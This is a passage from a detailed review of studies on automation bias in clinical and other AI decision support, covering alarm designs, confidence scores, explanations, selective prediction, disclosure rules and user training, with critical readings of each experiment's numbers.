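Trust rose anyway, perhaps because the students were responding more to the experimenters' openness than to the numbers. A trust rating is therefore a poor test of whether a disclosure has worked. Disclaimers on written advice can also have little effect on trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated their trust in advisory paragraphs at an average of 3.9 out of 5, and their trust stayed high whichever disclaimer accompanied the text.

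Designers can avoid the script's main fault by stating which group each percentage refers to, such as "24% of images without a mine" or "21% of alarms". Counts make this easier, because users cannot mistake "12 of 57 alarms were false" for a share of all images.

### Alarms that state a likelihood

The output itself can also indicate how likely it is to be wrong. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as a yellow warning for a possible target and a red alarm for a probable one. Most of the false alarms occur at the lower level, so users can discount it and still trust the higher one.

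Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. While calculating chemical orders, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container the system flagged, with no other information about it. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and each system flagged 68. After a practice block, the students learned how often each type of alert was right. They lost two points for each needless repair and each unrepaired fault.

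The last two rows of the table are calculated from the students' responses, on the assumption that students could not tell true alerts of one colour from false ones.

| | Red only | Red and yellow | Red, amber and yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alerts answered | 38 of 68 (43% right) | 16 of 16 (88% right) | 16 of 16 (88% right) |
| Amber alerts answered | – | – | 12 of 18 (50% right) |
| Yellow alerts answered | – | 12 of 52 (29% right) | 1 of 34 (18% right) |
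| Expected needless repairs | 21.8 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| Expected faults ignored after an alert | 12.8 | 11.5 | 8.8 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two colours than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faults they missed did not differ detectably.

Since both errors counted equally, an ideal user would repair a container only if an alert of that colour was right more than half the time. That policy gives 17 errors with either two or three colours, so the extra colour would not help an ideal user. It helped the students because they almost entirely stopped answering yellow alerts, whereas with two colours they answered about a quarter of them, and most of those repairs were unnecessary. The researchers therefore wonder whether the students were using the three-colour system as a simple alarm with a higher threshold. If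 so, a simple alarm with that threshold might have worked as well.

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey) reports an earlier experiment that is closer to radiology because some participants could check the raw data behind an alert. Participants answered about 70% of the alarms from a one-colour system. With a two-colour system, they answered 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings. Being able to check the data improved their decisions with both systems, but it worsened their performance on the other task only with the one-colour system. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) likewise found that people using a likelihood alarm answered more true alarms and fewer false ones, especially when their workload was high.

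Results with images are less encouraging. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Fletcher and colleagues in which rings on a simulated sonar display showed how likely each signal was to be a target. The rings did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

The names of the levels can also mislead. The "intermediate" category at UCLA sounds worrying, although women in it were slightly less likely than average to have cancer. Showing the cancer rate beside the label would correct that impression. But readers should not dismiss the category, because it contained a fifth of the cancers. Ignoring yellow alerts was sensible in the chemical plant because a missed fault was no worse than a needless repair, but a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

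### What regulators ask makers to disclose

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. Article 13 of the Act requires makers to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, known circumstances that could make it unsafe and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, override it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

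These duties do not yet apply to makers of diagnostic devices. Under the Act as adopted, they take effect for AI in medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that labelling describe how a device performed in testing, including in subgroups of patients, and its known limitations. One format it suggests is a model card, a short standard summary of what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it performs poorly. Such guidance does not bind makers by itself.

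Subgroup figures matter because an average can hide the most dangerous errors. Gitau gives the example of software that counts plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. The software could perform well on plasma cells overall but fail on the abnormal forms most common in aggressive disease. Gitau notes that reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI already call for subgroup analyses, but finds that published performance studies rarely describe clinical validation and later monitoring in enough detail.

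Neither Article 13 nor the American draft requires a maker to tell users the PPV and NPV at their own clinic. A maker could report the AUC, sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, and a radiologist would still not know how many of the day's alarms were likely to be false.

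## Marking or withholding doubtful outputs on single images

Error rates describe alarms as a group, so a reader who knows that one alarm in 74 is right still can't tell which one. Designers have therefore tried to mark doubtful outputs on individual images with confidence scores, highlighted regions, explanations and uncertainty flags. They have also tried hiding doubtful outputs.

### Confidence scores

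A confidence score is the software's estimate of the probability that its output is right. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the software is right, a reader can treat an output scored 95% as much stronger evidence than one scored 60%.

Uncalibrated confidence scores are often too high. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, trained a classifier to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Its scores averaged 88% on 15 test images, although it classified only 12 of them (80%) correctly. Recalibration lowered the average score to 80%.

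But one in ten outputs with a calibrated score of 90% is wrong, and the score gives a reader who disagrees with the output a reason to defer to it. In the same experiment, 50 laypeople judged the 15 images, saw the classifier's output and then gave a final answer. The classifier labelled one melanoma benign with an uncalibrated score of 94%, although 86% of the participants had identified it as cancer.

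The table covers the three images that the classifier got wrong, and counts only participants who were right at first.

| Display | Switched to the wrong output |
|---|---|
| No score | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Uncalibrated percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated score as a frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The differences could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that any of the scores protected people from wrong outputs.

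Only the frequency display made participants more likely to switch when the score was higher. Designers want people to use scores this way, but it doesn't help when a wrong output has a high score. The wording may also have exaggerated the differences between scores. For a score of 72%, participants read that the AI would label 72 of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The 51 is roughly 72% of 72, so by the same calculation a score of 95% would become 90 images and a score of 60% only 36.

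*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which better calibration did not improve people's decisions. One explanation is that a score can be right on average but wrong for the images on which the reader disagrees with it. Suppose that software gives each of 100 images a 70% chance of cancer, and 70 of them do show cancer. A reader finds 60 of the images suspicious, of which 54 show cancer, and 40 harmless, of which 16 show cancer. When she disagrees with the software, it is right only 40% of the time, so she will usually be wrong if she switches because of the 70% score. A more useful score would take her first opinion into account, but she would have to record that opinion before seeing the score.

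### Highlighted regions and explanations

A reader can discount an output if the box or heat map highlights something plainly irrelevant, such as a label on the edge of an X-ray. But a highlighted region doesn't show what the software detected there. A box around a real but harmless shadow can make a wrong diagnosis look well founded.

In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays online. After viewing each X-ray, they saw advice from a simulated tool called ChestAId, which was right for six of the eight. One group saw local explanations, boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The other group saw global explanations, which showed the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a statement that the tool had found the two similar.

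| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Boxes helped physicians more than examples did when the advice was right. When it was wrong, both groups usually gave a wrong diagnosis, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether or not it was right.

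The advice had a large effect on physicians' answers for individual images. On the one healthy X-ray, 92% of physicians were right when the tool was right, but only 30% were when it reported pneumonia. On an X-ray showing a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, 88% recognised the hernia when the tool did and 21% when it reported a normal image. The researchers chose at random who saw the wrong advice, so differences between the physicians are unlikely to explain these gaps. However, no one gave a diagnosis without advice, so the gaps combine the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. No group saw advice without an explanation either, so the experiment can't show whether either type of explanation is better than none.

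The tool displayed a confidence score that the researchers had chosen at random between 65% and 94%, so a wrong diagnosis was as likely to have a high score as a right one. Neither the score nor the type of explanation detectably changed how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Asking physicians which explanation they prefer may therefore be a poor way to choose one.

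An explanation should be most useful when it reveals that the software is using irrelevant evidence. In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians used medical records and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, a severe difficulty in breathing. Some predictions they saw came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

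About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction. When the model was biased, the heat map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed correctly 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points that figure changed with AI.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
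| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The gains from heat maps were similar, at 2.2 points with the biased models and 1.5 points with the standard one. If the heat maps had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased models. The Hospitalist reports that the biased models mainly reduced specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted false alarms. The researchers had expected the faults in the heat maps to be obvious. Radiologists might have noticed them more often, since they are more used to judging which parts of an X-ray matter for a diagnosis.

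Heat maps can also add little for specialists when the AI's predictions already help them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The last increase could be due to chance.

An explanation can also be correct and still support a wrong conclusion. A program might accurately describe a hazy area at the base of a lung but label it pneumonia when the cause is heart failure. Checking the description would not reveal the error. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong outputs. Explanations with many inaccuracies also worsened people's performance when the output was right. This suggests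 that an explanation is a useful warning only if it tends to be wrong when the output is wrong. The heat maps for the biased models met that condition but hardly helped, so users must also be able to recognise a bad explanation.

Written reasoning may be easier to check than a heat map. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment that gave radiologists advice from GPT-4, a language model, without correcting its errors. Radiologists were more accurate overall when the advice included step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a single diagnosis or a list of five possibilities. But overall accuracy includes cases where the advice was right, so this result does not establish that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors.

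### Uncertainty flags

An uncertainty flag turns the score into a simple warning about a particular output. But users may ignore the flag, as two pathologists did in the larynx experiment when they accepted dangerously mild diagnoses that the screen had labelled low-confidence. They may also take the absence of a flag as a guarantee that the output is correct.

Suppose that software gives 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and flags 150, including 60 of the wrong ones. Fewer than 5% of the other 850 are wrong, so readers have some reason to trust them more. If readers caught half of the errors before flagging was introduced, they caught 50. If they now catch 80% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the others, they catch 52. Nearly all of the benefit of flagging is lost because readers have become less careful with unflagged outputs.

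At the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), researchers presented a system that sorts mammography outputs into three zones. The rule-in zone contains cancer predictions that the system considers reliable, and the rule-out zone contains reliable predictions of no cancer. In the uncertain zone, it advises radiologists to use their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, gives these results:

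| | Unassisted reading | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| NPV | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Specificity, PPV and AUC did not differ significantly. (The article's summary gives the highest sensitivity as 93%.)

The work appears to have tested readers, because it included unassisted reading and one of the researchers, Manisha Bahl, called for "larger reader studies". But Hall does not say how many readers or cases it included. The three sensitivities would fit 37, 44 and 57 correct answers out of 60, so the results may depend on very few cancers.

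The case set was also highly enriched with cancers, since a third of the examinations that unassisted readers passed showed cancer. The increase in NPV is therefore weak evidence about ordinary screening. The results also do not show whether the zones reduce automation bias. To test that, researchers would need to report what readers did when the system placed a wrong output in the rule-in or rule-out zone.

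### Withholding the output

Selective prediction hides an output that is likely to be wrong, rather than just flagging it, and tells the user that it has done so. Researchers usually evaluate it by simulation, replacing each withheld output with the answer a person gave when working without AI. This assumes that people will respond to a withheld output as if there were no AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians reviewed records from a set of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none. The correct treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least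 four physicians had established each patient's diagnoses by reviewing the full record.

A model used the patient's chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic details to score each diagnosis from 0 to 100. A score of at least 50 meant the diagnosis was likely. The researchers selected 28 of the resulting 135 predictions, nearly all of them wrong, using the known diagnoses, which no real system would have. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to withheld predictions, but not how well software can identify its own errors.

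Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six had at least one of the 28 selected predictions. Of the clinicians, 125 were randomly assigned to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the selected predictions, along with the model's scores for the patient's other diagnoses. Before starting, they had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the model had predicted that the condition was present.

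The table covers only decisions about the selected predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments (false-positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false-negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses (false-positive rate) | 28% | 44% | 21% |
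| Missed diagnoses (false-negative rate) | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions reduced treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered five of those points. The true recovery may have been larger, because the 55% accuracy reported with wrong predictions withheld is lower than the error rates imply. If 41% of the patients who did not need a treatment received it and 42% of those who needed it did not receive it, accuracy should be 58% or 59%. The figures probably differ because the researchers estimated each rate with a separate statistical model.

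Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians missed treatments about as often when the predictions were hidden (42%) as when they were shown (41%), and more often than without AI (31%). Jabbour and colleagues warn that missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unnecessary one.

The evidence for the increase in misses is not very strong. Before the experiment, the researchers chose diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and withholding restored nearly all of it. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% could be due to chance, although the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

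The patients without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice might also have affected the comparison. But clinicians did not miss more treatments on the 107 predictions that were mostly right, so it is unlikely that they had become less careful in general. On those predictions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw every prediction and 83% when the model withheld the selected ones. Weighting both sets by their share of the 135 predictions gives overall accuracies of about 73%, 75% and 77%, so withholding had the highest overall accuracy despite the missed treatments.

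The effect of withholding predictions may also have depended on clinicians' prior experience with decision-support tools. Among the 181 clinicians who had not used such tools in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with withheld predictions. Among the 78 who had, they rose from 35% to 37%. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced users were older and more likely to be physicians.

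### Why a withheld output is not neutral

Clinicians were more reluctant to diagnose disease when told "the model defers to you" than when they had no AI (first column of the table). Their decision criterion for diagnoses rose by about 0.2, while their d′ hardly changed (0.86 without AI and 0.91 with predictions withheld). They responded to the message as if it were weak evidence that the patient did not have the condition.

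Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Others may have focused on the diagnoses that had a visible score. For example, a high score for heart failure seems to explain why a patient is struggling to breathe, so the clinician may not look as hard for pneumonia.

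The second explanation applies only when software gives several outputs for the same patient. Jabbour and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues on a wildlife conservation task, in which users saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. In that experiment, withholding wrong outputs reduced the harm they caused. A mammography program that gives one score per examination may therefore be less likely to cause this problem than a chest X-ray program that checks for many diseases.

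The message can also be informative, because software does not withhold outputs at random. Suppose a mammography program withholds its output whenever the calibrated probability of cancer is between 2% and 10%. A woman whose output is withheld is then at least three times as likely to have cancer as the average woman screened, so the reader should be more suspicious of cancer. Displaying the cancer rate among withheld cases might make this clear, but the experiment did not test it.

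A program also has to decide when to withhold an output. If all errors are equally harmful, the best rule is to leave the decision to the reader when

P(reader is right | image) > P(software is right | image)

An uncertain output is therefore not always worth hiding. If the software has a 60% chance of being right, it should leave the decision to a reader who is right 75% of the time on similar images, but not to one who is right 50% of the time. In the skin experiment, the classifier misjudged one lesion with a score of only 64%, but 88% of participants had also misjudged it on their own, so leaving the decision to them would have helped very few.

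Nalisnick and colleagues show that as readers become more expert, a program needs increasingly detailed information about where they do better. The program cannot apply the rule perfectly when readers use information it does not have, such as a woman's earlier mammograms or what she says about a lump. The rule also assumes that the program decides the remaining cases alone. If a reader makes every decision, what matters is whether that reader does better with or without the output.

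### When to show a confident prediction

People may work less hard when software is confident, so it could be better to hide some confident predictions or make them less precise. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), two of whom had earlier found that radiologists underweighted AI, tested this with an online fact-checking task in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People judged whether statements were true, using an AI's estimate of the probability and a link to a web search. The researchers measured effort by how long people took and whether they consulted other sources.

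People made less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own evidence. They also gave too little weight to confident predictions, and would have been right more often if they had accepted them. The researchers attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own evidence, whereas radiologists had given too little weight to the AI itself.

To choose a display, the researchers estimated V(x), the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing an AI probability of x. In an invented example, an AI gives probabilities of 60% and 90% equally often, and people are right 70% of the time after seeing 60% and 88% of the time after seeing 90%. Their average accuracy is 79%. If the AI showed 75% in both cases and people were right 76% of the time, the exact figures would be better. But if seeing 90% made people so careless that they were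 right only 80% of the time, average accuracy with exact figures would fall to 75%, and the vaguer display would be slightly better.

In the fact-checking task, people reduced their effort too little to make a vaguer display worthwhile. If people had to make every decision, the best policy was to show them the AI's exact probability. A display with three signals, similar to the three mammography zones, did about as well. If the AI could make some decisions alone, the best policy was to let it decide the cases where its confidence was high and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's probability for those cases made almost no further difference.

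A second round of the experiment tested five policies, and their accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the researchers' predictions. This is good evidence that the method works for fact-checking, but there are reasons to doubt that the same policies would suit radiology. The method assumes that people respond only to the probability they see and not to how the software expresses it, so the researchers stated every signal as a probability. Clinicians' response to "the model defers to you" suggests that wording matters to them.

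The method also assumes that the person's errors are not too closely related to the AI's. In the fact-checking task, the correlation between their judgements was only 0.13 to 0.20, measured separately for true and false statements. It may be higher in radiology, where the person and the AI judge the same image.

The experiment also counted a wrong "true" and a wrong "false" equally, which would be a serious mistake in screening. If a confident "normal" made readers careless enough to miss every unflagged cancer at the lower UCLA threshold, they would still be right about more than 99.9% of the unflagged examinations. A clinic using this method should therefore replace accuracy with a measure that gives missed cancers much more weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky note that this is possible. With such a measure, even a small drop in readers' effort could be a reason to hide confident "normal"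 outputs until the reader has examined the image.

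## Training users to expect particular errors

Readers who use a classifier for years learn far more about its false alarms than about its misses. Suppose a reader judges 5,000 screening mammograms a year with the software at the lower UCLA threshold. She sees about 2,060 false alarms, or roughly eight each working day, while the software misses about two cancers. She dismisses many of the false alarms within seconds, and further tests settle the others within weeks. A cancer that both she and the software missed may come to light only months or years later, and she may never hear of it.

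A clinician's own decisions limit what she learns about the classifier's errors. She discovers its misses straight away only when she finds the cancer herself, so those misses do no harm. Usually nobody checks the alarms she dismisses, so a correct one looks to her like another false alarm. Experience can therefore lead her to underestimate both the accuracy of the alarms and the risk of cancer when there is no alarm.

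### Doctors who saw the evidence

Immediate feedback does not always solve this problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated 60 invented patients who had an invented disease. The doctors believed that an AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. They decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

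The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group of patients. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
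|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the labels look right. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. To discover the error, a doctor had to leave out the untreated patients and compare recovery between the two groups. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, this comparison couldn't rule out a moderate difference, so a doctor who began by trusting the AI had some reason to keep trusting it.

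The second experiment is stronger evidence of a failure to learn, because the doctors gave high ratings to a drug that did nothing. In both experiments, their average rating for the "highly sensitive" group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. They may have based their ratings only on the patients they treated.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in laypeople. They acknowledge that the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that someone had validated the AI, so deferring to it may have been partly sensible. The task also involved no images. But a reader who calls back only the women the software flags is in a similar position, because she soon learns the outcome only for those women.

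### Warnings and practice with failures

The simplest form of training is a warning that the system can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people also need to see it fail. They analysed data from 23 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. For the others, the aid worked perfectly until the test.

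During the test, the aid missed two faults and later misdiagnosed another.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The groups were small, but the difference at the first miss is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second miss, the students who had received only a warning had caught up, presumably because they had learned from the first to watch the system. The other group had already learned this in practice, before a mistake mattered. A student who overlooked a fault in the simulation could soon see the readings leave their safe range, but a reader who overlooks a cancer gets no such signal. A warning alone may therefore leave her unprepared for much longer.

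Practice with misses did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of those who followed it had not checked all the relevant readings, but about a fifth had. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students practised with wrong diagnoses instead. Those students checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

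If the same is true of image classifiers, frequent false alarms will not teach readers to search unmarked images. Training would need to include misses, which readers seldom notice at work. Such training would probably reduce errors without eliminating them, since 18% of the students who practised with misses still overlooked the first miss in the test. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

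### Teaching where the classifier is weak

A clinician who has seen a classifier miss cancers still needs to know which kinds it tends to miss. *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with 21 pathologists who tried an AI for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know its strengths and limitations in advance, and what its makers had designed it to do best. They compared this to knowing the standards and habits of a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

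The same team, at Google, then wrote training materials for an AI that grades prostate cancer. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that figures for the AI's positive predictive value and sensitivity did not help pathologists decide when to follow it. The pathologists did not know how their own errors compared with the AI's. They wanted to know, for example, how likely they were to be overgrading a cancer when they called it grade group 2, and how likely the AI was to do the same.

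The team found that the AI was especially good at distinguishing grade group 1 from grade group 2, which pathologists sometimes confused. It therefore told pathologists to consider the AI's suggestion carefully when they were unsure between the two and the AI chose group 1. This rule is close to what an ideal user needs because it depends on the pathologist's own opinion as well as the AI's output.

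Twenty pathologists used the materials in an eight-week experiment, and 17 gave feedback afterwards. Only nine mentioned the rule, although all had received weekly reminders. With the AI, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without the AI, the figures were 71% and 69%. The rule may have helped, but more attentive pathologists might both remember a rule and use the AI better. The experiment also had no untrained comparison group.

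Such rules require detailed data on the classifier's errors. The Google team could not at first tell pathologists how well the AI handled crushed tissue, because nobody had labelled which slides contained it. A breast clinic would need to record which of its test cases included old scars or other features that might cause errors.

### Learning from worked examples

Users can also try to work out from examples when to trust an AI. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, using questions about short passages of text. Their simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people each worked through nine examples. After each answer, they saw the correct answer and the AI's, looked at two related examples, and wrote down a rule for when to trust the AI.

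Only 25 of the 50 participants wrote the right rules, even though a question's topic perfectly predicted whether the AI would get it wrong. Some rules were too broad. For example, some participants wrote that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. In the test, those with the right rules scored 63 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, while the others scored 54. People who wrote good rules may also have been better at the task generally.

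Fifty untrained people scored 58, the same as the average for trained people. However, the comparison disadvantaged the trained group, because only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The trained group did better on the questions they answered themselves but more often handed questions to the AI when it was wrong.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a way to give people the rules directly. Software searched for groups of images on which people wrongly used or ignored an AI's output, and a language model described each group in words, such as clear highways at night. People then took a short lesson on each group:

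1. They judged an example with the AI's output.
2. They learned whether they and the AI had been right.
3. They saw a description of the group, more images from it, how accurate people and the AI were on it, and advice on whether to use the AI there.

At the end, they repeated any lessons in which they had answered wrongly.

The researchers tested the lessons by asking people whether blurred road photos contained a traffic light. Everyone first received a card showing the AI's accuracy overall and on several kinds of photo.

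| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with AI, after examples and feedback only | 80.4% |
| People with AI, after full lessons | 82.6% |
| People with AI, after full lessons and with advice on each photo | 79.9% |

Full lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points over the card alone. Giving people the same advice as they judged each test photo added no benefit. The group given examples and feedback had a smaller, non-significant gain, which the paper treats as evidence that practice alone does not explain the improvement. But the difference between that group and the full-lesson group could be due to chance, so practice may explain much of the gain.

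The lessons had no detectable effect in a second task, where people answered exam questions with advice from a language model. This may be because the model was much better than people at the task and its explanations often included a warning that it could not answer with confidence.

### Looking for the AI's faults

Users might become more critical of an AI if they look for its faults themselves. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested such an exercise with 234 people who had to recognise fake hotel reviews. An AI gave them advice and highlighted the words that had most influenced it. Participants judged ten reviews before the exercise and ten after it, and the AI was right about eight in each set. During the exercise, they corrected the AI's highlights on eight other reviews, said whether its advice was right, and received feedback after each review.

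Participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% after it. They also became no better at rejecting wrong advice. Helpful switches fell most clearly, from 43% to 29%, among people who had examined the AI's worst outputs first.

He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people trust it too little. The choice of examples may have contributed, because the AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the exercise but only a fifth of those in the test. However, a control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback, and the changes in its performance did not differ significantly from those in the other groups, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. The exercise clearly did not help, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

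### Learning to be less certain

Training might also improve people's own calibration, meaning how well their stated certainty matches how often they are right. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that are a sign of cancer when there are too many.

The participants first judged 100 cells, learning the correct answer after each. They then judged another 100, seeing the output of a 94% accurate classifier after each answer. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were more extreme and matched the classifier's accuracy. A third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". Finally, everyone judged new cells without feedback or AI.

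Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between their estimates and the actual frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. At the start, participants in all groups were right about 70% of the time, but nearly half of their estimates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The cautious probabilities were closer to the level of certainty that the participants' own accuracy justified.

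They became less certain overall but did not learn which cells were harder to classify. Accuracy improved by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The experiment therefore does not show that a badly calibrated AI teaches people which errors to expect or helps them reject its wrong outputs. Participants made every judgement before seeing the AI's output, so the experiment did not measure automation bias.

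The result suggests that overconfident trainees could benefit from seeing more cautious scores during practice, but the same scores could make underconfident trainees worse. They would also be a poor choice for patient care, where people reading the images need to know how strong the classifier's evidence is. The paper recommends keeping any teaching display separate from the classifier's real probabilities and telling users about the difference. Participants took only one test, right after practice, so the improvement may not last.

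### Keeping the skill to catch errors

A reader who expects the AI to miss some cancers must still be able to find them without help, and using AI may weaken that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using AI to find growths in the bowel, with the AI on or off depending on the date. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

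Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

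The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so workload or unmeasured differences between patients could have contributed. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's marks, or made less effort on days without it. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not fall measurably, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial decline.

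In a published response, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may reasonably practise a task less when AI does it well and focus on other work. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate monitoring of doctors' performance with and without it.

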